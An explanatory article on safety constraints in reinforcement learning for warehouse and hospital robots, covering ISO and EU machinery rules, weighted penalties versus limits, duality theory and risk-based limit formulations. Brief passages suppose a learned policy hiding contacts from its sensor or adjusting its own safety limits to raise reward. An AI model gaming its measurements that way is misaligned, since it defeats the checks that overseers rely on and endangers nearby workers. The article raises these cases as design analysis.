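ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) sets out safety requirements for driverless trucks and ways to verify them. According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the brakes must engage when the power supply is interrupted, so a flat battery should stop the robot safely. The standard does not cover power sources, so the designer must decide how much charge to keep in reserve. It also excludes the hazards of trucks in public zones and refers to ISO 13482 for those. A supplier that moves a warehouse robot into a hospital corridor therefore can't assume that the robot's old safety case still holds. For picking arms,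 the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated guidance on sharing space with people that ISO had previously published separately.

The EU regulation turns several rows of the tables into prohibitions. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, detect people and obstacles near it, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Its design must also prevent collisions while it drives itself to the charger. This rule is useful because a designer who worries only about flat batteries might let a robot with little charge hurry to the charger.

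Annex III also states that no piece held by a machine may "fall or be ejected", but the obligations apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so not every dropped parcel is a breach. A constraint can cover cartons dropped inside a fenced cell, where the damage is mostly to stock, but dropping one beside a worker's foot needs a prohibition.

Two further rules apply to learned policies. A machine with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation's term for control that changes through learning, must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could cause a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. A policy that could adjust its own safety limits to increase its reward would break this second rule. If the state of the art makes the objectives of even these requirements unattainable, the manufacturer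 must come as close to them as possible.

The rule on pace is weaker. Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking into account the principle of "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". Robots that bring the next shelf as soon as the last one leaves come close to determining the work rate, and a pause like the one Amazon's Soteria team proposed would help. But the regulation defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move machinery. A manufacturer could argue that pickers do none of these things to the robots, so the rule doesn't protect them.

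The Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. The industry group CECIMO asked for a partial delay in January 2026, in its *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). The start date was still unchanged in August, when EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) appeared, and *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, gives the same date.

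The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation from the definition of a safety component, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

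This distinction resembles the one between a goal and a prohibition. A scheduler whose worst mistake is a traffic jam should fall outside the stricter regime, while a neural network that sets a robot's speed near people falls inside it if nothing else would stop the robot. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the Machinery Regulation requires third-party certification whenever machine learning performs a safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a technical one, to enforce prohibitions with conventional controls. This may partly explain why the UK government expects few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present, as stated in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

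Critics see a gap until 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record that could explain the failure. EUROGIP notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full. From January 2027, these include a duty to enable machines with self-evolving behaviour to record safety-related decisions, and to keep the data for a year. But the records are only for showing a national authority that the machine conforms, so the duty doesn't give the forklift driver or the safety representative access to them.

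### Safety rules in ordinary language

Some newer robots can follow spoken or written instructions because they run on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text and images. Designers can give these robots rules in ordinary sentences, such as "do not put cleaning fluid next to food", to address harms that nobody has built a sensor for.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models guided by written rules would judge behaviour as people did. They built a set of undesirable situations from real images and hospital injury reports. The best rules, which the researchers generated automatically, reached 84.3 per cent agreement with people's judgements and did better than human-written rules or no rules.

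The benchmark concentrates on situations chosen for their danger, so the remaining 16 per cent is not an accident rate, and newer models may do better. Still, a check that makes this many errors can't serve as a prohibition. It can reject a bad task before the robot starts, while a separate controller keeps the robot from hitting anyone. The designer must still define the task and movement space, as the EU regulation requires, which is harder for a robot that accepts open-ended instructions than for one that only carries totes.

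### Do constraints only move the problem?

The procedure depends on people choosing good signals, which leads to a common objection to constrained reinforcement learning. A badly written cost can produce a dangerous robot, just as a badly written reward can. For example, a robot with a bumper only on its front can stay within a limit on recorded contacts while its rear scrapes the racks. As Ray and colleagues put the objection, constraints move the problem of specifying what people want without solving it.

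The mathematics partly supports the objection. Suppose training has raised the penalty weight on contacts to $\lambda$ totes and the policy is exactly at its contact limit. If the policy hides one contact from the sensor, it can make one more real contact without exceeding the limit as measured, which is worth about $\lambda$ totes. A fixed penalty of $\lambda$ creates the same incentive to hide contacts, but that incentive never disappears, whereas under a limit it disappears only when the policy is below the limit, because the weight then falls to zero.

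Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with the main alternative, learning what people want from their feedback, because researchers who can learn a reward function from human judgements can learn a cost function the same way. They also conjecture that instructions about what to avoid are easier to learn and reuse when they are separated from instructions about what to do. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" is relevant whatever the robot is building.

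They present this as a conjecture, and their experiments do not test it. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, measures how much reward and cost a policy collects on a task, not whether a cost learned on one task works on the next.

The conjecture is most plausible for prohibitions that protect people. A company that moves from tote-carrying robots to hospital deliveries will want both machines to avoid hitting anyone. It can reuse that rule, which was easy to write in the first place, but not the method of detecting people. In the warehouse, a scanner near the floor may find nearly everyone, since the people there are mostly upright and trained. In the hospital, it has to find a patient in a wheelchair with one leg extended. An arm that pushes goods aside on a crowded shelf touches things constantly, so its sensors have to tell a hand from a box.

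Constraints on goods and floors transfer less well between sites. A limit on dropped totes is of little use in designing a robot for wet corridors, and a battery reserve that suits a warehouse may be too small for a hospital with slow lifts. The objection is largely right here, and designers need to choose signals for each new site and look for weaknesses in them.

A separate constraint makes mistakes easier to find if people can interpret its limit. Roy and colleagues accept that arbitrary cost functions can lead to unforeseen behaviour. They recommend costs that are always 1 or 0, so that the limit is the share of time a robot may spend in a given condition. A safety manager can compare "below the charge reserve for at most 1 per cent of the time" with the robot's log without knowing how the training worked. If the charge sensor is wrong, the log will be wrong too, so someone also has to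 check the aisles for stranded robots.

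## Choosing between a weighted sum, a set of trade-offs, a ranking and a constraint

After sorting the requirements, the designer must combine the goals, trade-offs and constraints, but not the prohibitions, into one mathematical problem that a learning algorithm can solve. This problem can take four forms, which can lead to different robot behavior even with the same measurements. Each form requires the designer to know different things in advance.

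Suppose a mobile robot has three driving modes and the site accepts at most 4 contacts with racks or other robots per 1,000 operating hours. All the numbers are invented. The last three columns show each mode's score if the designer multiplies its contacts by a weight and subtracts the result from its totes.

| Mode | Totes per hour | Contacts per 1,000 hours | Score at weight 4 | Score at weight 8 | Score at weight 14 |
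|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 56 | 52 | 46 |
| B | 75 | 4 | 59 | 43 | 19 |
| C | 100 | 6 | 76 | 52 | 16 |

With a weight of 8, one more contact per 1,000 hours counts the same as 8 fewer totes an hour, so each contact is as bad as losing 8,000 totes.

### The four forms

To use a weighted sum, the designer must know how many totes one contact is worth. No value of this weight, $\lambda$, selects mode B. B scores higher than A only if $75 - 4\lambda > 60 - \lambda$, which requires $\lambda$ below 5, and higher than C only if $75 - 4\lambda > 100 - 6\lambda$, which requires $\lambda$ above 12.5. The sum selects C when $\lambda$ is below 8, which breaks the limit, and A when $\lambda$ is above 8, which delivers 15 fewer totes an hour than B. Raising the weight from 7.9 to 8.1 therefore takes the robot from 6 contacts to 1.

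A Pareto frontier lets the designer postpone the choice of trade-off until after training. The designer trains many policies, discards any policy if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and shows the rest to a person who chooses. All three modes stay on the frontier, because each faster mode has more contacts. Nobody has to set an exchange rate or a limit beforehand, but the designer must know which measures matter, and someone with the authority to choose must be available afterwards. A frontier with six measures is much harder to read than a curve with two, and takes far more training runs to map.

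How the designer generates the frontier also affects which policies appear on it. Training one policy at each of many weights would find C and A but never B. A manager would see a gap between 1 contact and 6 and might mistake it for a physical property of the robot. Varying the limit instead of the weight finds B whenever the limit is at least 4 but less than 6.

A strict ranking, or lexicographic order, requires only that the measures be listed in order of importance. The software compares policies on the top measure and uses the next one only to break exact ties. Ranking contacts first gives A, and ranking totes first gives C. If the robot can also stand still all day, ranking contacts first selects that option, because a parked robot doesn't bump into anything. Rankings work better when exact ties are common, such as on a quiet day when several schedules produce no late orders.

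Maximising reward under constraints requires a limit on each constrained quantity and reason to believe that a policy can meet all the limits together. In the example, C exceeds the limit and B delivers more totes than A, so the constraint selects B. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2023) define the constrained objective so that it also ranks policies that exceed the limit. For the robot, fewer contacts are better until a policy meets the limit, and after that only the number of totes delivered matters. This makes the constraint a ranking in which all contact rates at or below the limit are tied.

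### Why the best policy may be a mixture

B is the best single mode within the limit, but a mixture of modes can do better, just as the coin toss between brisk and gentle driving did better than the gentle rule. If the robot picks a mode at random before each shift, with a 60 per cent chance of C and a 40 per cent chance of A, it averages exactly 4 contacts and 84 totes an hour, 9 more than B. However, most shifts run at 6 contacts.

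A chart of totes against contacts shows why. The mixtures of A and C form a straight line between the two modes. At 4 contacts the line is at 84 totes, so B, at 75, lies below it. A weighted sum picks the point furthest in one direction, which is always a corner of the region covered by the modes and their mixtures, except at the one weight where a whole edge ties. The limit crosses the line between A and C, at a point that only a mixture can reach.

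In a finite problem with $n$ constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $n$ states (Szepesvári, 2020, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*). A robot with a single limit on contacts might therefore need to randomise at only one junction and could drive predictably everywhere else.

In his own example, a system starts in either a left or a right state, and only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns a point of reward but loses a point on the constraint, whose average must not fall below zero. Starting on the right earns a point on both. If three quarters of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right in one third of those runs. If every run starts on the left, it must never move. The best action in the left state therefore depends on how often other runs start on the right, because all runs share one average. Similarly, a fleet policy trained with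 half the robots starting in quiet aisles could break its limit if most of them start in busy ones, even if every robot drives as it did before.

Szepesvári concedes that randomised policies are hard to justify in engineering. After a collision, an investigator who asked why the robot was driving fast would learn that the choice was random. Logging the random numbers makes the run reproducible but doesn't make the decision easier to defend. However, ruling out randomness loses 9 totes an hour in the example, and in the worst case the loss can be the whole difference between the best policy and the worst. It also makes the search harder, because checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. For a robot that shares aisles with people, who need to predict its speed, B may still be worth the lost totes.

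### What the best multiplier leaves undecided

Many training methods treat the weight as a Lagrange multiplier and look for its best value. The theory behind them compares the constrained problem with a *dual* problem. For one cost with limit $d$, the dual function is

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \left[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big) \right]$$

For a policy within the limit, the second term is zero or positive. So $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the reward of the best feasible policy, whatever the weight. In the example, $g(\lambda)$ is the largest of $60 + 3\lambda$, $75$ and $100 - 2\lambda$. It is lowest at $\lambda = 8$, where it equals 84. If the robot can use only the three pure modes, the best feasible reward is 75, so there is a *duality gap* of 9. If it can also mix modes, the best feasible reward is 84 and the gap is zero.

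*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap vanishes for constrained decision processes in general. The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof relies on a policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some third policy, whose reward and costs are the averages of the other two's. The best achievable reward, plotted against the limit, therefore has no dents of the kind B would make, and only a dent could cause a gap.

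Weights and limits therefore trace the same Pareto frontier, once randomised policies are included. However, finding the weight 8 and then training on a single reward does not guarantee a policy that meets the limit. Szepesvári calls the assumption that it does the scalarisation fallacy. At a weight of 8, A and C both score 52, as does every mixture of them, so an algorithm that maximises this reward perfectly may return C, with its 6 contacts. The designer could not detect this problem from the score.

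He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she does, so knowing Bob's strategy doesn't tell her how to play. But unless she also plays each option a third of the time, Bob can exploit her strategy by changing his own. In the driving example, the 60–40 mixture is the only combination of A and C that gives no reason to change the weight. The weight should rise if the robot always ran C and fall if the robot always ran A.

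The theorem also does not give a way to solve the problem. Calculating $g$ at even one weight means finding the best policy for that weight, which is usually intractable. Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks, but the guarantee weakens over long horizons. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$, the occupancy measures of the network and the policy differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Battery planning needs a horizon at least as long as $\gamma = 0.999$ gives, and with $\epsilon = 0.001$ the bound at that $\gamma$ is 1, half the largest possible difference.

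Another assumption is that the robot faces one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) contains a counterexample in which a policy must meet its limit for a whole range of probabilities. The duality gap in that example is above zero and closes only when the range shrinks to a single value. A site that wants one limit to hold on both dry and wet floors needs this kind of guarantee.

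### Adding the multiplier to the state

Paternain and three co-authors concluded that methods which adjust the policy and the multiplier together converge to the optimal solution under mild conditions. Two years later, the same four researchers qualified this, showing in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021) that such methods do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy.

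Their counterexample is a monitoring task that would suit a hospital robot. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two wards and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the wards, and from a ward it can either stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, but no useful weights exist. If time in each ward is worth less than time at the base, the robot is best off spending half its time at the base, and the weights don't make it divide the rest evenly. If one ward is worth more than the base and the other ward, the robot stays there forever. If all three are worth the same, every policy is optimal, so the weights don't favor the right one.

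Their remedy is to make the multiplier part of the state. During training, the policy learns how to act for every value of the multiplier, which is an ordinary single-reward problem. During operation, the software keeps updating the multiplier, and the policy responds to its current value. For a cost, the update after each period $k$ is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\text{cost measured in period } k - d)\big)$$

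where $\eta$ is the step size. In the driving example, let each period be 1,000 operating hours and $\eta = 1$. While the multiplier is below 8, the robot runs C, and its 6 contacts raise the multiplier by 2. Above 8 it runs A, which lowers the multiplier by 3. The rises and falls balance when the robot runs three periods of C for every two of A. So it arrives at the 60–40 mixture without anyone having calculated it and without a random draw.

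Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the long-run average then meets every requirement with probability one, provided that some policy can meet them all with some margin. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the most that any single step can differ from its requirement. A smaller $\eta$ reduces this loss but makes the robot slower to correct itself.

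These guarantees apply only while the multiplier keeps updating. An engineer can't stop the updates and freeze the policy, because the frozen policy would be either A or C. A reviewer therefore has to examine the update rule as part of the robot's software. In the published algorithm the multiplier starts at zero, so the example robot would run in its fastest mode for at least the first 4,000 hours. Starting the multiplier above 8 would avoid this.

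Contacts are also rare. A single robot takes weeks to accumulate 1,000 hours. A fleet of 200 robots takes only five hours, but a count of about 4 contacts will still vary a lot by chance.

The experiments so far are small simulations. In one, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The main reward was zero throughout, so the test shows that the method can satisfy several constraints at once but does not measure how much productivity it preserves. In the three-location task, the augmented policy changed its behaviour as soon as the multiplier crossed the switching point. A conventional method, which had to relearn its policy each time, took about 8,000 more rounds to change and violated the requirement by a larger margin in the meantime.

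Other researchers add the running total of the cost to the state instead. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) gives the policy the exact cost accumulated so far and reduces its reward when it breaks the limit. This method can also handle limits on the chance of a bad run. An earlier version by Sootla and colleagues makes the penalty infinite, so that almost no run breaks the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to prove bounds on both the lost reward and the total violation.

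### Whether one reward can express every goal

These methods recover something close to a single reward by giving the robot a memory. This bears on the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He claims that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one number. If he is right, every constraint could be written as a reward, even if nobody has yet worked out how.

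Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the claim holds. They start from a person's preferences between uncertain histories, such as a 50 per cent chance of one shift and a 50 per cent chance of another. A reward that depends only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to call them equally good.
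- *Transitivity*: the preferences don't run in circles.
- *Independence*: if the person prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of Z doesn't reverse the preference.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- *Temporal indifference*: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event. This factor is the discount.

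A limit on an average breaks independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. The same happens with the driving modes. A manager who applies the limit of 4 prefers B to C. If each is mixed half and half with A, the mixture with B averages 67.5 totes and 2.5 contacts, and the mixture with C averages 80 totes and 3.5 contacts. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the manager prefers the one with C, which violates independence. Continuity fails because the manager ranks B above A and A above C, but no mixture of B and C is exactly as good as A. B alone is better than A, and any chance of C pushes the average over 4, which makes the mixture worse than A.

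A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the manager's preferences are the problem. If every contact does the same damage, the fifth is no worse than the fourth, and a sharp line between them makes no sense. Suppose a contact is as bad as losing 3,000 totes. After subtracting damage, C is then worth 82 totes an hour, the mixture 72 and B 63, so keeping to the limit loses value. This is a good argument where people know the damage and can compensate for it. It is weaker where the limit comes from a contract or a safety case, because the manager then has to meet it however bad a contact is.

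Skalse and Abate require a reward to put all policies in the right order, not just to lead to the right final policy. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly. They proved that a reward can do this for a task with several measures only if the task amounts to a linear weighting of those measures. Constraints and strict rankings both fail, apart from trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. For example, a ranking that puts fewer contacts first must place a policy with 2.000 contacts and 30 totes ahead of one with 2.001 contacts and 65 totes. A weighted sum gives that order only if a contact has more than 35,000 times the weight of a tote. Smaller differences in contacts require even larger weights, so no fixed weight works for every pair of policies.

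A steeper penalty, subtracting 0.2 times the cube of the contact rate, does select B, with a score of 62.2 against 59.8 for A and 56.8 for C. But this formula uses the robot's average contact rate, which can't be calculated from one step at a time, as a single reward requires. Skalse and Abate point out that an algorithm could still optimise smooth formulas of this kind directly, by adjusting the policy in whatever direction improves the formula, though that would go beyond ordinary reward maximisation.

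They also show, in the hypothesis's favour, that for any single policy that doesn't randomise or use memory, some reward makes that policy optimal. A designer who already knew how B drives could reward the robot for driving that way, but would then have little need for reinforcement learning.

Another of their results concerns rules about what a robot *could* do, as opposed to what it does. One example is "always be able to return to the start", and "always be able to reach a charger" has the same form. For one building, a designer can write an ordinary reward for such a rule by working out which states would leave the robot stranded. No single reward expresses the rule for every building, so the designer has to repeat this work when the chargers move.

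In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) agree that no fixed reward can express constrained problems in general, but they recast these problems as a game in which one player improves the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. In each round, the policy player solves an ordinary reward problem, so standard algorithms remain useful. The designer gives up only the idea that one set of weights, chosen at the start, is enough.

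### Why nobody can look up the right weight

Even if a suitable weight exists, the designer can't calculate it from the safety requirement. Ray and colleagues observe that no mapping from requirements to weights can be checked before the algorithm runs. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the robot may learn nothing. The underlying reason, according to Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, is that the right weight depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer normally doesn't know.

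A change to the building can therefore alter the effect of a weight. Suppose the weight is 9 and the robot runs mode A, with 1 contact. The site then resurfaces its aisles, which raises mode C from 100 totes an hour to 110 with the same 6 contacts. The switching point moves from 8 to 10, so the next time the robot is trained it will adopt C, and contacts will rise sixfold even though the objective has not changed. A robot limited to 4 contacts would have run B both before and after the resurfacing.

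The position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar case for machine learning in general. A coefficient has no meaning on its own because it converts between quantities with different units, whereas a limit has the same units as the quantity it limits. Coefficients also rarely transfer from one problem to another. These difficulties grow when there are several requirements, as Roy and colleagues found with their video-game character. The paper also argues that a constrained method can find the solution in a single run, which is optimistic for robots because constrained training has its own settings to tune.

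*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that finding a suitable weight can require training with different values and measuring the results. The researchers tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each simulated environment, looking for the one with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. They chose 0.3 in a simple grid-like room and 1 in a navigation task. When a simulated car replaced the simpler robot in that task, no tested value qualified, so they used 0.3, which came closest. A value below 0.3 might have qualified, so the result doesn't prove that no weight would work.

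A designer can't fully verify a limit in advance either, because only training or analysis will show whether any policy meets it. But an impossible limit is easier to notice than a wrong weight. The measured contact rate stays above an impossible limit, whereas a wrong weight still produces a policy with a good score.

### Which form to use

A weighted sum is simpler to train than the alternatives and is the better choice in several common situations.

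| Situation | Form | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measures have known prices and no required level | Weighted sum | Electricity and detergent against the value of the cleaning | That whoever bears the loss receives the compensation |
| Every plausible weight gives the same policy | Weighted sum | If everyone puts a contact at 12,000 totes or more, A wins whatever the exact figure | The switching point, again after any change to the site |
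| The team only wants to know whether a robot can learn the task in simulation | Weighted sum | A first prototype of a new gripper | That nobody carries the weight over to the live robot |
| A contract, standard or safety case sets an acceptable average rate | Constraint | At most 4 rack contacts per 1,000 hours | That some policy meets all the limits together |
| The site needs a limit but can't accept random changes in behaviour | Constraint, with a search restricted to non-random policies | Mode B in an aisle shared with people | How much output the restriction costs |
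| Nobody knows yet what is achievable, or departments disagree | Pareto frontier, then a constraint at the chosen point | A hospital that has to balance night-time noise against floor area | That the designer swept limits as well as weights |
| One measure matters only when another is exactly tied | Strict ranking | Choosing the robot with the least battery wear when several would arrive on time | That small differences in the top measure are real and not noise |
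| A single occurrence would be unacceptable | None of the four | Hitting a person | That a control outside the policy prevents it |

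## Setting the limit and deciding what kind of limit it is

A limit of 4 contacts per 1,000 operating hours could apply to the yearly average, to nearly every shift or to the worst shifts, and each version can lead to a different policy. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations and conclude that limits that must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward than limits on an average.

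In the table, $Z = \sum_t c_t$ is a robot's total cost over one shift, without discounting.

| Kind of limit | Formula | Warehouse reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}[Z] \le d$ | Contacts average at most 0.04 per shift |
| Probability of exceeding a total | $\mathbb{P}(Z > B) \le \delta$ | At most 2 per cent of shifts have any contact ($B = 0$, $\delta = 0.02$) |
| Average over the worst cases | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(Z) \le \beta$ | The worst 1 per cent of shifts average at most 2 contacts |
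| Expected peak | $\mathbb{E}[\max_t c_t] \le b$ | The hardest impact of a shift averages at most 20 joules |
| Every step | $\mathbb{P}(c_t \le \xi_t) = 1$ for all $t$ | The robot never exceeds the speed limit of the zone it is in |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(Z) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1} q(u)\,du$$

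where $q(u)$ is the total that a share $u$ of shifts stay at or below. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is the average over the worst 1 per cent of shifts.

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also considers "anytime" limits, which the running total must meet throughout the shift. These matter for battery charge because recharging can bring the total back down. A robot that went flat at noon could still meet a limit on the net charge used by the end of the shift, as long as it was recharged before then.

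### Two policies with the same average

Suppose two policies each work 100 ten-hour shifts. Policy X has one contact in each of four shifts, and policy Y has four contacts in a single shift. Both average 4 contacts per 1,000 hours, so a limit on the average contact rate either allows both or rules out both.

| Measure | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average contacts per shift | 0.04 | 0.04 |
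| Share of shifts with any contact | 4% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 1% of shifts | 1 | 4 |
| Average over the worst 5% of shifts | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A 2 per cent cap on the share of shifts with any contact rejects X and admits Y. A limit of 2 on the average over the worst 1 per cent of shifts does the opposite. If the site used the worst 5 per cent instead, X and Y would tie again.

*SteinGate* (2026) limits $\mathbb{E}[h(Z)]$, where $h$ is a smooth function, chosen by the designer, that converts a shift's total into a measure of harm. If $h(z) = z^2$, X scores 0.04 and Y scores 0.16. If $h$ is close to 1 for any shift with a contact and 0 otherwise, X scores about 0.04 and Y about 0.01. The designer has to decide how bad the fourth contact in a shift is compared with the first. If one contact already closes the aisle for the rest of the shift, the next three add little harm and Y is better.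 If four contacts could bring down a rack that one would only scratch, X is better.

Training algorithms often replace a cap on a probability with something easier to calculate, which can reverse this choice. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a bound that needs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total. For the chance of at least one contact, the bound is

$$\mathbb{P}(Z \ge 1) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (1-\mu)^2}$$

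This bound gives 4 per cent for X, which is exact, and about 15 per cent for Y, whose true figure is 1 per cent. Any policy that passes the test meets the cap, but the bound rates X as better than Y even though only Y meets the cap.

The rule for updating the penalty weight can also change the limit. In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raised the weight by 0.01 after each episode that broke the constraint and lowered it by 0.01 after each one that didn't. Because the steps are equal, the weight holds steady only when about half the episodes break the constraint. To hold that share at 2 per cent, each increase would have to be 49 times as large as each decrease.

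### From contacts per thousand hours to a number in the software

At one decision a second, 1,000 hours contain 3.6 million steps, so 4 contacts per 1,000 hours is about 1.1 in a million per step. If the rate is steady, dividing it by $1-\gamma$ gives the discounted total:

$$\frac{4}{3{,}600{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1-0.99} \approx 0.00011$$

The limit depends on how often the robot makes decisions. If engineers raise the rate to ten decisions a second but leave 0.00011 and $\gamma = 0.99$ unchanged, the limit allows 40 contacts per 1,000 hours. The conversion also assumes that the software counts each contact once. If it counts every time step of touching, a robot that makes one decision a second and leans on a rack for five seconds uses up five contacts.

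The assumption of a steady rate can fail. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 99 per cent of the weight falls on the first eight minutes. A robot that starts each shift in an empty charging area might have no contacts in that time. It could then make contacts at about 100 times the intended rate for the rest of the shift and still meet the limit. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) avoids this by limiting the undiscounted total for each episode and using discounting only in the network that predicts future costs.

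### Training on near misses

If a training episode lasts 1,000 steps, a policy exactly at the limit has a contact about once in 900 episodes. Ten thousand episodes would contain about 11 contacts, which is very little to learn from. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023) that when the limit on an episode's total is close to zero, the policy often fails to improve or ends up well over the limit. One reason is that the algorithm can't easily identify which of thousands of actions was at fault.

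Designers therefore train on near misses, such as passing within half a metre of a rack at speed. The robot-navigation study uses a layered cost that starts before a collision and encourages the robot to keep its distance. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated test tasks, includes costs that grow as the robot moves deeper into a hazardous area.

Suppose that 1 in 200 near misses ends in a contact. The limit of 4 contacts per 1,000 hours then becomes 800 near misses, or 0.22 per episode, which is frequent enough to train on. But this ratio depends on the robot's policy, which training changes. The robot might learn to keep well clear of racks in open areas, where near misses are common and mostly harmless, and have more of its near misses while cutting blind corners. If 1 in 50 near misses now ends in a contact, 800 near misses produce 16 contacts, four times the real limit, even though the robot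 still meets the near-miss limit used in training.

Some contacts also happen without a near miss first, such as when a load slips sideways into a rack. But in a narrow aisle, the robot may always be within the near-miss distance, so the policy learns to avoid the aisle. Designers should measure the ratio again after every retraining, separately for corners, aisles and stations, and base the limit on the worst one. They still need to count real contacts over enough test hours before release.

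### Weighing severity

If every contact counts as 1 toward the limit, a nudge and a crash count the same. Yet a 600-kilogram robot carries 3 joules of kinetic energy at 0.1 metres per second and 675 joules at 1.5 metres per second. Weighting contacts by energy distinguishes the two, but a limit on the total still allows one crash in place of 225 nudges.

Separate limits for light and hard contacts prevent the robot from trading one kind for the other. But if the site accepts only one hard contact in 10,000 hours, training will almost never produce one. The designer can limit speed near racks instead. To keep every impact below 10 joules, this robot would have to drive below about 0.18 metres per second, so the site has to decide where driving that slowly is worth the lost time.

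Another method gives each violation a chance of ending all future reward. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it for robots that both move around and handle objects. The chance grows with the size of the violation $c_i^+$, up to a maximum $p_i^{\max}$:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max} \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

The function "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, so once a violation reaches $c_i^{\max}$, making it worse has no further effect on the chance. Because $c_i^{\max}$ follows the largest violations in recent training, the scale tightens as the policy improves. This gives the policy a useful signal throughout training, but a safety manager can't read a limit in joules from the scale.

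### Limits that no policy can meet

If forklift drivers bump parked robots 5 times per 1,000 hours, no driving policy can meet a limit of 4 contacts per 1,000 hours. More often, a policy can meet any one of the limits but not all of them together. A parked robot with a full battery may meet the limits on contacts and charge, but it breaks any limit on late deliveries. When the limits can't all be met, methods that raise a penalty weight while a limit is broken will keep raising it until the policy largely ignores the reward.

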